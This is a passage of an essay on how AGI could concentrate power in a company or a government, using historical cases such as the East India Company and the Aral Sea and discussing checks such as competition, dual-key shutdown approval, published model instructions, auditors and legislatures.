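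He also considers what would happen if AGI were cheap. Small organisations could run it on their own computers, so no company could coerce a region by withdrawing it. But cheap AGI would solve only part of the problem, because employers and rulers would need other people's work no more than they would if AGI were expensive.

### Between too strong a state and too weak a one

A government strong enough to control Harrow might itself be hard to control. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier apply this idea to AGI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

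A state could become too strong because it no longer needed people to watch and manage its citizens. *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a blog post on the paper, gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had many informers but couldn't watch everyone at once, whereas AGI could. Carvalho cites evidence that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helps them prevent more. A state could also become too weak if companies, criminals or rich individuals had better AI than its police and regulators, in which case Harrow could ignore a fine.

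People in the cut-off region are safest in the corridor, where the government can punish Harrow and the courts, voters and press can punish the government. A weak government can't make Harrow restore the service, while one that can seize Harrow at will can restore it but can also cut off the next region that votes against it. If AI helped regulators read a million of Harrow's records in a day, Parliament and journalists would need similar help to check on the regulators.

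Bullock, Hammond and Krier want governments to adopt AGI in ways that strengthen human oversight, with technical limits on surveillance and a right to appeal to a person. This would reduce the danger of a government that is too strong as well as one that is too weak, since a government that refused to use AGI might become unable to regulate anyone. But the theory doesn't define the corridor's edges precisely. Someone who fears Harrow and someone who fears ministers could both accept the theory and still disagree about whether the government needs more power.

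### Bengal and the Aral Sea

The East India Company is the best-known example of a company that governed people who couldn't hold it to account. In 1765 this English trading company, which had its own army, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Four years later a famine began that killed at least a million people and perhaps ten million, and the company kept collecting taxes. Bengalis couldn't elect its directors or choose another ruler, and news took months to reach London, where many members of Parliament owned the company's shares.

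Parliament placed the East India Company under closer supervision in 1773, largely because the company was running out of money and had asked for a loan. The company continued to rule much of India until 1858, when the British government took over. Indians still couldn't remove their rulers or otherwise hold them to account. Another famine killed millions of Indians in 1876–78.

Soviet planning shows similar failures under public ownership. From the 1960s planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea, in Central Asia, to irrigate cotton fields. By 1990 the sea had lost nearly half its area. Fishing towns ended up miles from the water, and the wind spread salt and farm chemicals from the dry seabed. The blog post on the narrow corridor blames the failure of Soviet planning on a lack of information. But these planners expected the sea to shrink and thought the cotton was worth it, so better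 computers wouldn't have changed their priorities. Censors kept most criticism out of the newspapers until the late 1980s, and the fishermen couldn't vote the planners out or take them to an independent court.

Parliament could discipline the East India Company once the company needed a loan, but no higher authority could discipline the Soviet government, which is some evidence that companies are easier to stop. However, the company's rule lasted until 1858, and an AI company with enormous profits might never need to ask a government for money. Modern democracies are also very different from the Soviet Union, and listed companies now face courts and journalists that the East India Company could mostly ignore in Bengal. The people who suffered under the East India Company and the Soviet government had no vote, no other supplier and no independent court. AGI could be dangerous whether a company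 or a government owned it if it left people in that position.

### Checks that work on both

Several independent developers would protect people better from a company than from a government. If Harrow cut off the region, a competitor could serve it instead. The same competitor could replace a public AI service, but only if the government allowed it to operate there. More developers also increase the chance that one will be careless with a dangerous system.

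The developers would need to be independent in practice as well as legally separate. Carvalho gives the example of an investor who buys 51 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 per cent of each of ten companies worth $10 billion, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten more worth $1 billion. The investor now controls 111 companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits. A regulator who looked at each market separately might see plenty of competition. Carvalho therefore wants regulators to measure how much of the economy one person or organisation controls. He notes that Senator John Sherman, after whom America's first federal antitrust law was named in 1890, wanted to prevent an "autocrat of trade" as well as high prices.

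Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now, even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly. They argue that companies need some temporary market power to make innovation worthwhile, and that price controls would slow progress. This is a good argument if the main concern is the price of AI, but it is less convincing if the concern is power, because a company that had become dominant could use its money and influence to block the rules that had seemed safe to postpone.

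Dividing control would limit the power of either owner. A law could require a judge's approval before anyone cut off AI services to a whole region. Harrow's founder and the prime minister would both have to give reasons to someone who didn't work for them. The law might allow a 48-hour emergency shutdown without approval, in case of a dangerous fault. But the rule would be useless if the owner could choose the judge or operate the switch without the judge's consent. It would therefore be safer to build the requirement into the system, so that a longer shutdown needed digital keys from both the owner and the judge.

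Published model instructions would let outsiders see whether an AI system had orders to favour the founder or the ruling party. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would also have AI systems refuse to help anyone, including the people who run the company or the government, seize power illegally. AI workers could then provide some of the protection that disobedient employees and soldiers provide now. This works only if the systems follow the published text, which someone would have to test. A government could also keep its military systems' instructions secret. And whoever writes the rules on refusal would have great power, since a badly written rule could make an army's AI disobey a lawful order from an elected government.

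Outside auditors could check whether a system followed its instructions and who had changed them. To make this easier, Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents operate through a new kind of company that must have identifiable human owners. Each of the company's official actions would carry a digital certificate that led back to those owners. They don't expect enough companies to adopt this voluntarily, so they think the law would have to require it. The certificates would help investigators find out which company had cut off the region, but they would still need internal records to learn which person gave the order.

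The case of the inspectors general suggests that auditors would be of limited use if the owner could dismiss them. A company's auditor could report to a regulator, and a government's to a legislative committee with an opposition majority. A government's auditor would also need clearance to read secret records and the right to publish at least a summary of any wrongdoing.

A legislature can require all of these checks of both companies and the government. It can also summon witnesses and change the law when it finds a new kind of abuse. But legislators may depend on AI companies for donations, or on the prime minister for promotion. Carvalho suggests choosing some of them by lot from the whole population, as ancient Athens did for many public offices. These legislators wouldn't need campaign donations, but they would know less about government than experienced politicians, and voters couldn't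 vote them out. Carvalho accepts these drawbacks because he thinks AI will make human expertise less important in government. The legislators would then depend more on AI for advice, so they would need access to a system that neither the government nor the company under investigation controlled.
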